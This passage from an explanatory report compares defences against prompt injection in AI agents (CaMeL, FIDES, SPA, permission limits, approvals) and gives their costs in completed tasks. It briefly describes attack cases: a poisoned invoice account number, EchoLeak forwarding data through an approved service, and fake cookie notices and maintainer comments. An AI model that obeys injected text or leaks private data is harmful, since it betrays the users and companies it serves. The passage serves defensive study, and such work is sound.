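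A stranger probably couldn't exploit these gaps with an email alone, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. The danger is greater if the worker pastes hostile text into her own request, because CaMeL treats that request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of CaMeL's three main gaps, along with manipulated output and indirect leaks of this kind.

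### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that reads everything into one context window. In the table, "checks" means that the software enforces the information-flow policies. The number of attacks excludes cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

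| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The basic agent performs poorly with policy checks because reading one untrusted message makes its whole context window untrusted, and the policy then blocks most of its later actions. FIDES keeps untrusted text in named variables, so its planner can keep working.

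The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both have checks. That comparison is fair, but a company deciding whether to add protection would compare FIDES with the unprotected agent. Completion then falls from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES, if the four groups of tasks count equally.

A better model could recover some of this loss. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as requiring the agent to see untrusted text to choose its next action, so most of the failures there came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a later OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. But in banking, 44% of tasks depended on untrusted text, often because the user had asked the agent to read a file and do what it said. FIDES already completed nearly as many banking tasks as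 the remaining 56% would allow, so a better model would help less.

No attacks succeeded, but the researchers had marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark more of them, which would probably block more legitimate work.

Other tests found similar losses. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models. DRIFT, which limits an agent to actions planned from the user's request, lowered completion with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 46%. Progent, which restricts tool calls, and ROPE, which tracks where values come from, lowered completion by at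 most seven percentage points on the main tests. Ma also helped develop ROPE.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its version of the test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. These results may understate CaMeL's performance because they come from a competitor's adaptation. CaMeL writes the code that handles a tool's results before seeing any, so it needs to know their format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit the format and that CaMeL needs it to perform reasonably well. Adding the format to the descriptions takes modest effort and only has to be done once.

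These defences also increase token use for agents that operate a computer screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports overheads of 1.88 times for a version of CaMeL, which plans once, and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES, which sends its planner the full history at every step. Fixing the plan also gave limited protection on a screen. If the plan includes closing a cookie notice, an attacker can display a fake one, and the agent will click it without departing from its plan.

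### Labels that survive until tomorrow

An agent with a memory needs these protections to last between requests. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number, so paying it can send the money to the wrong account even if the invoice has no hidden instruction.

The SPA system stores the invoice with a label that marks it as untrusted. On Tuesday, the planner receives a description of the stored item but not its contents, and writes a complete plan. Before running anything, SPA checks the plan, finds that an untrusted value would determine where the money goes, and rejects it. SPA doesn't let the planner try again, because repeated feedback might help the planner produce a plan that passes the check.

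No attack on SPA succeeded on the standard AgentDojo tasks, and 0.2% succeeded on a new version whose tasks span several requests. But SPA can't distinguish an attacker's account number from a genuine supplier's, because both come from outside. Turning on its information-flow checks lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the standard tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer ones. SPA's memory worked well with the checks on, retrieving an available stored result 89.9% of the time when a later request needed it.

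Garby and colleagues have tried to prove that such systems work as intended. They designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used a computer to check their proofs about it. Their agent, Randori, completed about as many banking tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs cover how labels travel through a program, so they can't show that a company chose the right labels or policies.

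It is harder to define what a proof should establish, since a useful assistant discloses some information on purpose. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure in this relative sense if

leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference)

The hijacked model must not add any leaks. An assistant can meet this standard and still disclose too much if its plan would share that information even without an attack.

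### Permissions, links and records

A company can also limit the damage without redesigning its agent. Under the principle of least privilege, each tool gets only the access its job requires. For the email task, the software company could replace a general email tool with one that can only answer the open ticket, and limit the record tool to the record of the customer who sent it. A hijacked assistant could still send that customer a bad reply, but it couldn't send anyone else's record to a stranger.

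*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permission limits on 609 combinations of task and attack. It inserts the harmful tool call directly, as though the attacker had already hijacked the model. This is sensible for a control meant to work after injection succeeds, because the model's own caution can't make weak permissions look strong. Even without the defence, some inserted calls did no harm because the agent had not yet loaded the data they needed, so a failed attack doesn't always mean that the permissions worked.

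NVIDIA also recommends limiting outgoing data. The company running the assistant could remove web addresses from its answers and set a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may contact. The EchoLeak attack got past a similar list of approved sites by using a Microsoft service on the list to forward the data, so the company also has to check what each approved site can do.

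For its forum-post example, NVIDIA advises processing the post and the internal documents in separate model calls. A hijacked call would then have no private text to send, which removes one part of the lethal trifecta. However, the two results still have to be combined, and if a third call does this, an instruction copied into the forum summary could reach a model that also has the private text.

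A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files and the network but, as with NemoClaw, it cannot limit the harm the agent does through channels it is allowed to use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox for an assistant that analyses databases, but warn that the assistant can still leak data through the charts and answers it is supposed to produce.

NVIDIA advises developers to require human approval or stronger sanitization before an agent writes anything to memory that could affect shared data, and to let users view and delete what it has stored. For example, a company could let its assistant save a worker's preferred answer length without approval, but require approval before it saves a new billing address.

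The company also needs an audit record that connects documents to actions, so that staff know which documents to remove after an attack. For each tool call, the software can save the time, the tool's inputs and the ID of every chunk in the context window. This log shows only what was in the context window, so it can't prove that a forum post caused a suspicious email. Information-flow labels can narrow the search by showing which sources each value in the email came from.

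### The promptware mitigation table

Brodt and colleagues rate groups of defences by the stage they address, how they help and what they cost. "Prevents" means that a defence blocks the threat, "reduces" means that it makes success less likely, and "limits" means that it reduces the harm after a compromise. These are some of their ratings for controls outside the model:

| Control | Stage | Effect | Loss of usability | Effort to install | Effort to maintain |
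|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Initial access | Reduces | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separating instructions from data, including CaMeL | Initial access | Prevents | High | High | Medium |
| Least-privilege tools | Lateral movement | Reduces | Medium | High | Medium |
| User confirmation | Persistence, actions on objective | Reduces | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Sandboxing | Actions on objective | Prevents | High | High | Low |
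| Secret markers in private data | Actions on objective | Limits | Low | Low | Low |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Actions on objective | Reduces | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements based on written criteria, not measurements, and others can reasonably disagree. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say a sandbox would not make their database assistant less useful, whereas Brodt and colleagues rate the loss of usability from sandboxing as high.

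Brodt and colleagues conclude that all the preventive measures significantly reduce usability. This partly follows from their definitions, because they rate the loss of usability as high whenever a measure places hard limits on what a system can do, and preventive measures usually do. Their ratings include an exception, though, because they say that programmable rules for an agent's behaviour can be preventive, with a loss of usability from low to high depending on how strict the rules are.

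A company that used this table to choose one control per stage could also misjudge the protection it was getting. The table lists a fixed plan under initial access, although a fixed plan lets hostile text into the context window and limits what that text can do there. It lists least privilege only under lateral movement, while NVIDIA recommends it for preventing the final harm.

The table is more useful for showing which problems have received little attention. It lists seven types of defence against the attacker's final actions, but only three against command and control, three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance by a hijacked model. Narrow permissions would probably help against reconnaissance as well, since a model can't search through files it can't open.

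### Approvals for agents that work for hours

User confirmation suits the email task fairly well. The support worker asked for a reply, so she expects to see one before it goes out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reviewing it would be a small burden in a desktop program but harder by voice. Even a careful worker could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

The case for human approval is weaker when an agent works alone for hours. If an agent asks for approval once a minute for four hours, and each request takes ten seconds to read, the reviewer spends 40 minutes on 240 requests. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They also doubt that most people could judge the commands an agent runs on a computer. An attacker can also mislead the reviewer, as Choi and colleagues showed with their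 fake maintainer comment.

The system could ask for approval less often, but it would then have to know when to ask. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking the flow of data could make human review more efficient. An assistant could send routine replies on its own and ask only when untrusted text would determine the recipient or private data would leave the company. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes a related system of risk tiers, with stricter checks for more sensitive operations. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper shows how many approval requests a worker would get in a day or how many bad ones she would catch.

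People also disagree about how much an agent loses when software restricts its choices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant loses little by following a fixed plan, because it should rarely need untrusted text to choose its next action. Costa and colleagues' figure of 5% for office tasks is consistent with this, but their figures of over 40% for banking and Slack are not. An agent is likely to lose even more in a long investigation. For example, an agent trying to find out why a customer can't log in has to read an error message before it knows what to try next, and some of those messages may come from outside.

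*AgentDyn* (2026) supports this concern. It tested defences on tasks that change as the agent works, and all the defended GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one. A newer model might handle the restrictions better. Vague requests also increase the risk of a successful attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let a document decide what to do, and at most 63.9% when the request was more specific.

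Google added confirmations to Gemini after the calendar attack, while Anthropic reduced the approvals that Claude Code requires by default on several plans. These choices are largely compatible, because opening a window in someone's home and editing a test file carry different risks.

Published research doesn't yet show how far a company can safely reduce approvals. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 of the papers it classified (19.6%) reported security, delay, usefulness and cost together. For the software company, the safest use of a long-running agent is probably to let it investigate and draft freely with narrow, read-only access, and have a person approve the few actions that send data out or change an account.
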